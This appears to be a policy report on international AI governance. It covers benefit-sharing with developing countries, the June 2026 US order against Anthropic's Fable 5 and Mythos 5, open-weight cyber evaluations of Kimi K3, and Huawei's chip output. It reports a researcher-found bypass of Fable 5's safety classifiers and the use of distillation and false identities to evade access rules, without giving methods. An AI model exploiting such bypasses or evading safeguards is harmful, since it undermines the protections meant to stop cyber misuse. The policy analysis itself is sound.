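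The Montreal Protocol had other advantages over an AI agreement. Chemical companies could profit from the phase-out of CFCs because they had substitutes to sell. CFC emissions can also be detected by sampling the air, which would not reveal a secret training run. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of one banned CFC, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The protocol also let non-members escape its trade ban if they complied fully. An AI club of American allies has yet to offer China a similar exemption.

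### What developing countries ask for

In their policy documents, developing countries mostly ask for the ability to build and run AI, not just subscribe to someone else's model. At a summit in Havana in 2023, the Group of 77 and China rejected technological monopolies that hinder their development. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy prioritizes building skills and infrastructure, attracting investment and managing risks.

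India plans to deploy more than 38,000 graphics processors as public infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). An Indian official, Saurabh Garg, also proposed an international platform called Maitri for countries to share computing power, data and models. The UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD (2025), suggests a global hub to transfer AI technology and coordinate technical help, perhaps modelled on the UN's climate technology centre.

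Some countries may need basics such as internet access before they can benefit from shared AI technology. Dennis and colleagues report that about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, and that only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, or $240 a year, which is at least a fifth of the average annual income in a low-income country. Skilled people also emigrate, and reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022. If a coalition pays for training without creating local jobs, the people it trains could end up working for its own companies.

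Developing countries also want a say in the terms. 118 countries had joined none of the seven international AI governance initiatives that a UN advisory body examined. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* notes that people disagree about what counts as a benefit and even about what "sharing" means. O'Keefe therefore wants recipients to take the lead in deciding what they receive.

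Researchers have suggested several ways to deliver the benefits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes a Frontier AI Collaborative that would buy or develop AI systems and distribute them to people whom companies neglect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* draws on global health, where some patent owners pool their rights or license them on different terms to different buyers. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines sharing economic gains and transferring technology with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. This approach is close to O'Keefe's but starts from the needs of poorer countries.

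### China's competing offer

China included "shared benefits" among the principles of its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and promised to support AI infrastructure and access to AI products in developing countries. In 2024 it sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, which the Assembly adopted by consensus. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. The United States offered a partnership in 2024 that pledged $100 million for capacity-building and wider access to AI.

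The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have also published the weights of some of their strongest models. A country can download one without first agreeing to regulate its developers or admit inspectors, and can keep using it whatever happens to its relations with China or the United States. This reduces F, the value of what a coalition could withhold, because losing access to a slightly better American model is a small penalty for a ministry if a free one meets most of its needs.

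China's infrastructure offer is probably weaker. A free model still needs chips to run on, and Chinese firms want to keep most of the advanced chips they can get. Data centres built by Huawei would also depend on Huawei for repairs, so the recipient would exchange one foreign supplier for another. A coalition can therefore offer more in computing capacity than in models, at least while its members control the best chips.

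JOLT Digest argues that the United States should make its offer first, to set the terms of later talks and to keep China from forming its own group. China has already made several offers, so the coalition would have to compete on quality and reliability, because matching China's lack of conditions would defeat the coalition's purpose.

### Making the promises believable

Recipients have reason to doubt rich countries' promises. Only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. Dennis and colleagues also describe a more cynical tactic, in which a leading state restricts a technology that would have spread anyway and then offers to relax the restriction as a "benefit". A country that suspects this may accept whatever benefits it can get while preparing to leave the coalition.

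*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests proceeding in small, reversible steps and placing valuable resources in escrow, which a side would forfeit if it broke the agreement. A neutral body could decide whether a recipient has broken the rules, so that a country does not lose the AI its hospitals use over an unrelated dispute with Washington. The supplier could still withdraw the benefits, but this would make recipients less afraid of that power.

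A coalition could begin by offering internet connections and narrow applications, which Dennis and colleagues consider low-risk, and ask for little in return. It could reserve hosted access and guaranteed computing for countries that regulate their developers, and chips at monitored sites for those that have complied for several years. It would have little reason to share its newest weights or its chipmaking know-how, because it could not take them back. Countries that want technological independence would still be disappointed, and some of them would choose Chinese open models.

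A rival such as China would want more than a share of the benefits. *Sharing the AI Windfall* separates benefit-sharing from "power-sharing", which changes the balance of power between giver and recipient. China might insist on some control over American systems before it stopped developing its most advanced AI, because money and model access alone would leave it dependent on its main competitor. But Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which sharing technology with a rival narrows the gap and leads a lagging state to join a race it would otherwise have avoided.

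The supplier's promises may also become harder to believe as AI improves. If AI eventually made the supplier so rich and secure that no other state could punish it, it could stop sharing and lose almost nothing. A government that expects this would want its benefits early and in a form it can keep, but those terms would also make it easiest for that government to break the agreement.

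## Restricting access to the models themselves

The US order of June 2026 against two of Anthropic's models showed that access to hosted models can end within hours. Control of a model can be nearly complete while the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, but it ends the day the weights leak. Chip controls instead weaken gradually as smugglers move more shipments.

Users are also harder to identify than chip buyers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that requests can reach a model through a customer's sales platform, coding tools or automated agents. The developer may see only an American company's account, even if a Canadian employee typed the question. US law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so a developer cannot rule out an export just by confirming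 that the user is in the country.

### Weights, answers or access

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things a government might control: a model's weights, its dangerous answers, and any use of the running model. Weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they never leave the developer's servers when customers use a hosted model, so controlling them would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees. Controlling dangerous answers would depend on the developer's filters. Controlling all access is the simplest to order but has the weakest legal basis.

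The US rule of January 2025 that divided countries into tiers for chip sales also required licences to export model weights. It applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimate for GPT-4. JD Supra describes the requirement as worldwide, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note an exception for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries, unless they were exporting to an arms-embargoed country. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad on chips made with US technology.

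Open-weight models were exempt, which avoided the impractical task of licensing files that anyone could download. But the exemption also let a developer escape the control by publishing its weights, which would spread the model further than any licensed sale. The government never enforced the rule, so nobody knows whether developers would have done this.

### From staged release to the order of 12 June

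Developers were already restricting access themselves. Anthropic had initially judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). It instead gave vetted organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. These organisations were in more than 15 countries and included hospitals, power companies and water suppliers, according to *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (The Straits Times).

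On 2 June Anthropic opened Glasswing to European bodies including NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report in *Access is Not Safety*. They say these bodies received Mythos 5, but Anthropic released that version a week later, so they probably began with an earlier one. The Straits Times reported in mid-June that the EU was still seeking access, which suggests that European access was incomplete.

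On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Anyone could use Fable 5, but smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each request and blocked those that looked dangerous. This kind of staged release sorts users by trust and purpose, regardless of nationality.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The order bound Anthropic, and the big cloud platforms had no other source for the models, so companies that used them through those platforms lost access too.

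According to a Reuters account of the letter in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. They threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. The first was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and the second was a regulation that lets the government require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries.

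Both grounds are open to challenge. The Commerce Department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the military-intelligence rule against every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick which tests he had relied on and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The later rule on rented chips raises a similar doubt about remote access.

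### The dispute over the danger

The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow and said it revealed a few minor, known flaws. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

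Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models found the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had produced code to exploit a flaw, every model tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but more than 80 security executives and experts had already signed a letter supporting its position. One expert, Alex Stamos, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only the restricted Mythos models could turn such code into a fully autonomous attack.

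The government has published no evidence contradicting Anthropic's account of this bypass, so the public record supports that account. That record does not rule out a worse bypass of Fable 5. Anthropic says that perfect resistance is probably impossible and that someone will probably find a much broader bypass eventually.

The choice of target also raised suspicion. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. A coalition that restricts models would need to apply the same standard to every developer, or its members could reasonably suspect that a control was based more on politics than on danger.

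### From a nationality ban to a list of partners

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic's own foreign staff also regained access, so they could resume work on making the models safer. Anthropic agreed to work with the government on standards for releasing the two models, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

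The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating the return of Mythos 5 to foreign Glasswing partners. On 1 July it announced that access to both models was restored, but did not specify which of those partners had regained access.

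A list of approved institutions is much easier to apply than a nationality test, because the developer can check a few hundred organisations in advance. However, the first list contained no foreign institutions. Semafor reported that American officials had objected to Glasswing partners they considered too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. The US government could therefore object to a partner in an allied country even if it met Anthropic's standards.

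OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement without being ordered to. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider release. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating bypasses. The scale would rate each bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily an attacker could use it or others could discover it. Allied governments could use such a scale as a shared test for when to intervene, provided that someone other than the developers applied it.

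### The G7 talks

The shutdown came three days before a G7 summit in Evian, France. Diplomats told Reuters that leaders discussed giving "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models. Much of the discussion took place with Lutnick at a dinner on 15 June. The White House said only that it had open communication with its allies and wanted to resolve the security concerns.

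President Emmanuel Macron said on 17 June that he expected progress on wider access within weeks. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that he argued nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment. The leaders' joint statement asked financial and cybersecurity officials to assess the effects of frontier models on financial stability, productivity and jobs. It did not establish a right of access, and Washington settled the dispute two weeks later through its talks with Anthropic.

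The order came at a damaging time for the coalition. It was meant to keep the tool from China and Russia, but it also cut off allies, without consultation, from a means of defending their own networks. That same month, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, and American officials were asking allies to give up sales of chipmaking equipment for the sake of shared security.

### Open weights and the Kimi K3 test

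An order to a developer does not restrict access to a comparable model that anyone can download. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3's hacking ability and published a joint assessment on 23 July.

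Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results of two tests. In ExploitBench, a model tries to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
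|---|---|---|
| V8 flaws that let the model run any code it chose, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind, but it had finished an attack that only closed models had completed before. Ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of 5% would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Kimi K3's overall cyber score is also uncertain because it is based only on ExploitBench.

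The testers turned off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An ordinary customer would face those safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and anyone with the weights can train them away. The gap is therefore probably smaller than the table shows for a criminal choosing between Kimi K3 and a closed model. It is closer to the table's figures for a vetted defender with access to a less restricted model such as Mythos 5.

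Running Kimi K3 still takes hardware, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips. At the H100 price used in MIRI's draft agreement, those would cost about $2 million, which a government or large company could afford but most lone hackers could not. Because each copy needs chips to run, chip controls can limit how many copies of an open-weight model a restricted state runs, even when they cannot stop the state from obtaining the model.

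In July, after reports that the US government was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued publicly that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite to officials that week. Limits on American users would do little to stop hostile governments, which could download the same files elsewhere. They might make sense where a Chinese company still operates the model or can see its users' data, but the case is much weaker for a copy that an American company runs on its own servers.

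The United States restricted exports of strong encryption software in the 1990s, but academics published the methods, programmers shared the code, and the government dropped most of the controls by 2000. Frontier models are harder to reproduce because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars and only a few companies can do it. Restrictions on these models could therefore last longer if all of those companies, including the Chinese ones, keep their best weights private.

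### Training on another model's answers

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the competitor sends the model many questions, saves the answers and trains a smaller model to imitate them. The smaller model will probably be best at the kinds of task the competitor asked about.

The developer sees only a customer asking many questions, and a competitor can spread those questions across many accounts. Blocking foreign users would remove the easiest route. But the hackers behind the 2025 espionage campaign used Anthropic's models through ordinary commercial accounts, so false identities can evade a nationality rule here too.

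Fable 5's safeguards covered distillation as well as cyber attacks, biology and chemistry. When they flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that at launch users saw a notice of this switch except in cases of suspected distillation. Without the notice, a competitor could unknowingly train on weaker answers, and an honest researcher could get worse results with no explanation.

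### Guaranteed access and hosting at home

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent countries to negotiate guarantees like the ones these countries seek for energy and defence supplies. A supplier government would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies before restricting it, exempt the allies' essential users and offer a remedy if it broke the agreement. The exemptions could cover hospitals, power companies and national cybersecurity agencies.

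The main objection is that a government may break such a promise in a crisis, when it matters most. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI models with GPS. The United States stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Guarantees may also come with conditions, such as limits on cooperation with China.

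Countries that make chipmaking equipment can bargain for better terms in a way that countries without that industry, such as Kenya or Brazil, cannot. If the US government wants the Dutch government to stop ASML from servicing machines in China, the Dutch could ask for guaranteed model access in return. Each side could then withdraw something the other needs, which would make the guarantee more believable than a promise alone.

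A country can also prepare for a cut-off by running models on its own soil. Woodward and Rogoyski advise essential services to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback. They recommend storing the weights locally, because a government can close a download site as easily as a hosted service, and practising the switch to the fallback. They estimate that enough computing for sensitive government work would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

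This would have reduced the disruption in June, but the fallback would be weaker than the best closed models at the cyber tasks for which allies wanted Mythos. A country would also depend on China or an American company to keep publishing new weights, and local data centres would still need foreign hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects. About 70% of the projects had at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American.

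### A joint developer without the superpowers

The most ambitious remedy is for middle-sized economies to build frontier models together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with strong research and industry that cannot individually match the United States or China. Unlike the allied project Belfield described, this partnership would not include the United States. Members would own the models, so no foreign government could switch them off.

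The economic case is that the cost of training a model, unlike the cost of running it, does not grow with the number of users, so ten countries can share one training run for a tenth of the price each. Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. Members would also pool specialised data and try to bring researchers home. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people who left long ago for American companies and may not want to return.

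Computing power is the larger problem. Abecassis and colleagues count 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States in October 2025 and 79,000 in the rest of the G7. The EU plans up to five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. Even if Europe built all five on time, together they would have slightly fewer chips than one American site, Colossus 2, which Woodward and Rogoyski report already has some 550,000.

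Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership need not match American spending. They point to DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came close to frontier performance for less money. But both remained behind, and the Blueprint accepts that members would probably have to invest far more to keep up. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that any country outside the two leaders is on a credible path to independent frontier AI, though they support regional pooling of computing power.

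Hatz, who also worked on the Blueprint, and Andersson Lipcsey add that newer methods let data centres in different countries work on the same training run, so Europe might not have to find enough electricity for one enormous site. They acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated the newest of these methods at the scale of the largest models.

They also value the partnership for safety. Members could reward honesty in training and set their own pace, while a country that only buys access has no say in how a developer trains and tests its models. But they concede that shared ownership would not make the partnership cautious by default. Members would join to escape dependence, and if their models fell behind, they would feel the same pressure to hurry as the companies they wanted to replace.

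The partnership would also have to buy most of its chips from American designers, under American licences. The US government could deny members the chips for their next model, though it could not switch off a finished one running on their own servers. Members would have some protection if the partnership included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, since American chip designers depend on those countries' chipmaking machines and memory chips.

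## Judging whether the restriction works

A partnership of middle-sized economies would depend on American chips because good alternatives are scarce. If Chinese chips became a real alternative, the coalition would lose much of its leverage over such buyers, and over China itself. Members therefore need to know how fast China is catching up and how their own controls affect that pace.

Whether the controls are working depends on their goal. The trade economist Rogowsky writes that American officials first spoke of delaying China, but by 2022 wanted to degrade its military technology and keep "as large a lead as possible". If the goal is to deny China AI chips entirely, the controls have already failed, since Huawei makes hundreds of thousands of them. Delay is harder to judge, because it requires comparing China's progress with the progress it would have made without the controls.

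| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | How far the restricted state can replace imports | The chips' quality and any foreign parts in them |
| Yield, the share of chips that work | How much worse equipment adds to costs | Subsidies that cover those costs |
| Share of world compute | How much AI the state can train and run | Chips rented abroad or hidden at home |
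| Gap between models | How soon the state gets a given capability | Unreleased models, and how many copies the state can run |
| The coalition's costs | Whether members can afford to continue | Sales lost years later to new competitors |

### Huawei's output and the foreign parts in it

Huawei designs the Ascend, China's leading AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, when Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's 2026 output is about 880,000 and Nvidia's is about 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei.

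Many of these chips are only partly Chinese. Engineers who took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese firms had bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the United States restricted it in December 2024. That was enough for one to two million Ascends. Epoch AI divides the 2026 output by the memory Huawei probably used:

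| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips therefore need foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, it would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than it makes in 2026 with HBM from all sources. Nvidia's output would have roughly quadrupled over the same period.

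China's memory shortage should ease later in the decade. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, could process 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and analysts expect its capacity to reach 100,000 by the end of 2028. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

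By then the weaker processors will hold Huawei back more than the memory does. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. SMIC has no EUV machines, and Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own until after 2030. 羅 reports on the Chinese business site Huxiu that Huawei's Yu Chengdong admitted China's advanced factories cannot supply enough chips for both phones and AI.

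SMIC plans to raise its advanced production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The DUV machines that Chinese factories stockpiled make this more plausible, as long as engineers can keep them running. But wafer counts are a poor measure of chip output without the yield, which outsiders mostly have to infer. One clue to the yield is that Huawei made the processors in its 2026 chip smaller, at about 400 square millimetres each, compared with 665 in the 910C.

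A larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, the share of pieces with no defect is

Y = e^(−AD),

where A is the area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. If D were 0.2 per square centimetre, a figure chosen only for illustration, 26% of the larger processors would work and 45% of the smaller ones. Huawei would get about 1.7 times as much working silicon from each wafer, but each chip would have less of it. A rise in the number of chips can therefore hide a step backwards in size.

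H100-equivalents have a similar weakness, because they compare chips' peak arithmetic speed and ignore memory and software. By memory bandwidth, the Ascends that Huawei could make with Chinese HBM in 2028 would equal 3.2% of Nvidia's output instead of about 1%. Accounting for software, however, would make Ascends look worse. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

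Comparing Huawei with Nvidia also leaves out other Chinese firms, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, and other American ones, such as Broadcom. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the chips Google uses, in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than twice what Huawei will make in the whole year.

### China's share of the world's compute

Abecassis and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI compute in 2025, China 15% and the EU 5%. They used a dataset of AI supercomputers and counted only 231,000 H100-equivalents in China. Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents made up about a third of China's total, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. The supercomputer count seems to have missed most of China's chips. It probably missed many American ones too, so the shares may be more reliable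 than the counts.

In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China. An earlier estimate of 15% for China used a different method, so the difference doesn't show that China's share has fallen by a third.

Neither figure includes the computing power Chinese companies can use abroad. If rented chips supplied a quarter of China's capacity by the end of 2026, as the Institute for Progress estimated, and China had 10% of the world's compute on its own soil, it would be using about 13% in total. The November 2026 rule on remote access could reduce that total without changing the number of chips in China.

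A national total also doesn't show how much computing power one developer can use at once. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. It has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China may have larger clusters that outsiders have not identified. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute unless suppliers have to check who their customers are.

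### Converting a compute gap into months

A share of compute is easier to interpret as a delay. If the leader has r times as much compute as the follower, and the leader's compute grows by a factor of g each year, the leader had the follower's present amount

t = 12 × ln(r) / ln(g)

months ago. Shares of 75% and 15% give a ratio of 5. If compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year, the gap is exactly one year.

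Fivefold annual growth describes the largest training runs better than it describes the whole stock of chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of only about 2.5 a year since 2024. When growth is slower, the same ratio between the leader's computing power and a rival's means a longer delay, because the leader took longer to build its advantage.

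Better training methods shorten the delay. At the rate of improvement Scher and colleagues cite, the same chip can achieve three times as much a year later. If both countries have the same methods, the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × g a year, and the follower reaches any given capability sooner.

| Compute ratio | g = 5 | g = 2.5 | g = 5, with better methods | g = 2.5, with better methods |
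|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (75% and 15%) | 12 months | 21 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| 7.2 (72% and 10%) | 15 months | 26 months | 9 months | 12 months |

Researchers who compare finished models usually find a shorter lag. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Abecassis and colleagues give three months for certain capabilities in one passage and more than six months in another.

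These figures don't necessarily contradict the compute gap, because they compare open models with closed ones, while the compute shares compare countries. American companies publish some open models, and Chinese companies may keep some of their best ones private. Developers can also copy published methods or train on a stronger model's answers, and so catch up without matching the leader's chips. But tests of released models miss what the leaders use internally. While Anthropic held its Mythos model back from the public, the gap between public models was smaller than the real one.

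The largest difference is that a model lag doesn't measure how much AI a country can run. A country four months behind with a tenth of the world's compute may have a model nearly as good as the best one but be able to run far fewer copies. If the coalition fears a rival having even one dangerous model, the controls have delayed that by months at most. If it wants to limit how widely a rival's armed forces and companies can use AI, the compute gap matters more, and the controls may be working better than the model tests suggest.

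### Shortage and its causes

Chinese companies openly say they are short of chips. In September 2026, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that "we do not have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China" (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Huawei therefore sells only small quantities abroad. Chip sellers like to advertise strong demand, but Xu was also admitting that Huawei was losing sales.

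Rising prices support his claim. 羅 cites a Reuters report that sellers were quoting 20% to 50% more for the Ascend 950DT, a version designed for training, than two months earlier. The price of the cheaper 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000.

Xu expects many Chinese developers to begin training on the 950DT in 2027, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. Some may already be training large models without Nvidia. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. If the claim is true, Chinese hardware can now support a very large training run, but that would not show how the model compares with the best or what the run cost.

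Researchers cannot tell from a shortage alone how much of it the controls caused. Memory is scarce everywhere, and Epoch AI notes that even Nvidia is reducing the memory in its next flagship chip. Chinese demand would also have grown without controls. To isolate the controls' effect, researchers need a comparison. For example, they could compare the same Chinese factories' progress with tools the coalition restricted and with similar unrestricted tools, before and after the restriction.

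The available evidence falls short of this. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that Chinese chip production sped up as American controls tightened, and suggests that scarcity encouraged Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. This correlation does not establish that the controls were the cause, because the AI boom would have encouraged both chip production and efficiency anyway. Clayton and colleagues' study of earnings calls comes closer, because the companies themselves linked their extra research to the controls, but their statements do not show whether that research succeeded.

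A comparison between restricted and unrestricted tools would have problems of its own. The Chinese government is likely to give the most help to firms working on whatever the coalition has restricted, so researchers could not easily separate the effect of the restriction from the effect of that help. Factories also bought machines before the restrictions took effect, which would make a ban look harmless for the first year or two. China has only a few firms in each line of business, so one firm's luck could decide the result.

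### What the controls cost the coalition

The controls harm the coalition through lost sales and any retaliation by China. ASML stands to lose part of its Chinese business, but the chip designers have so far lost less than the fall in their Chinese market shares suggests. Nvidia's share fell from 95% to almost nothing in a few years, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*, yet the company earned $89 billion from data centres in one quarter of 2026. As long as customers elsewhere want more chips than Nvidia can supply, it can sell them the chips it cannot sell in China. Lost sales would rise sharply if that demand weakened.

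Retaliation can hurt more quickly. In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven rare earth metals and the magnets made from them. On 9 October it also claimed authority over goods made in other countries, much as the United States does with its Foreign Direct Product Rule. According to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*, a foreign company would have needed Beijing's permission to export a product containing more than 0.1% Chinese rare earth material, or one made with Chinese rare earth technology. The rule also barred sales to military users.

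President Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. He and President Xi then met in South Korea at the end of October and agreed to a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States delayed its rule extending trade restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies (Clark Hill, *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls*, 2025). Two days after the first suspension, China also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers.

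China has since renewed both suspensions, but only briefly. The October 2025 controls stay on hold until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The ban on gallium and the other materials stays on hold until 27 January, as Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports. China still requires licences for these materials and forbids sales to the American military. The trade truce also expires on 10 January, and in late November Washington announced plans for a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods.

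China's retaliation got the United States to delay the subsidiaries rule, and a similar exchange a few months earlier had ended the licence requirement for chip design software. The main controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines survived both deals. This suggests that China can bargain away the coalition's newer measures more easily than its central ones. Two deals are not much evidence, though, and the United States later decided to license H200 sales to China, which shows that it may loosen a central control for its own reasons.

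### Nexperia and who pays for retaliation

A government may find retaliation harder to accept when another government provoked it. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands, makes simple chips for cars. Tan (2026) recounts how an American rule led to shortages at European carmakers in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*.

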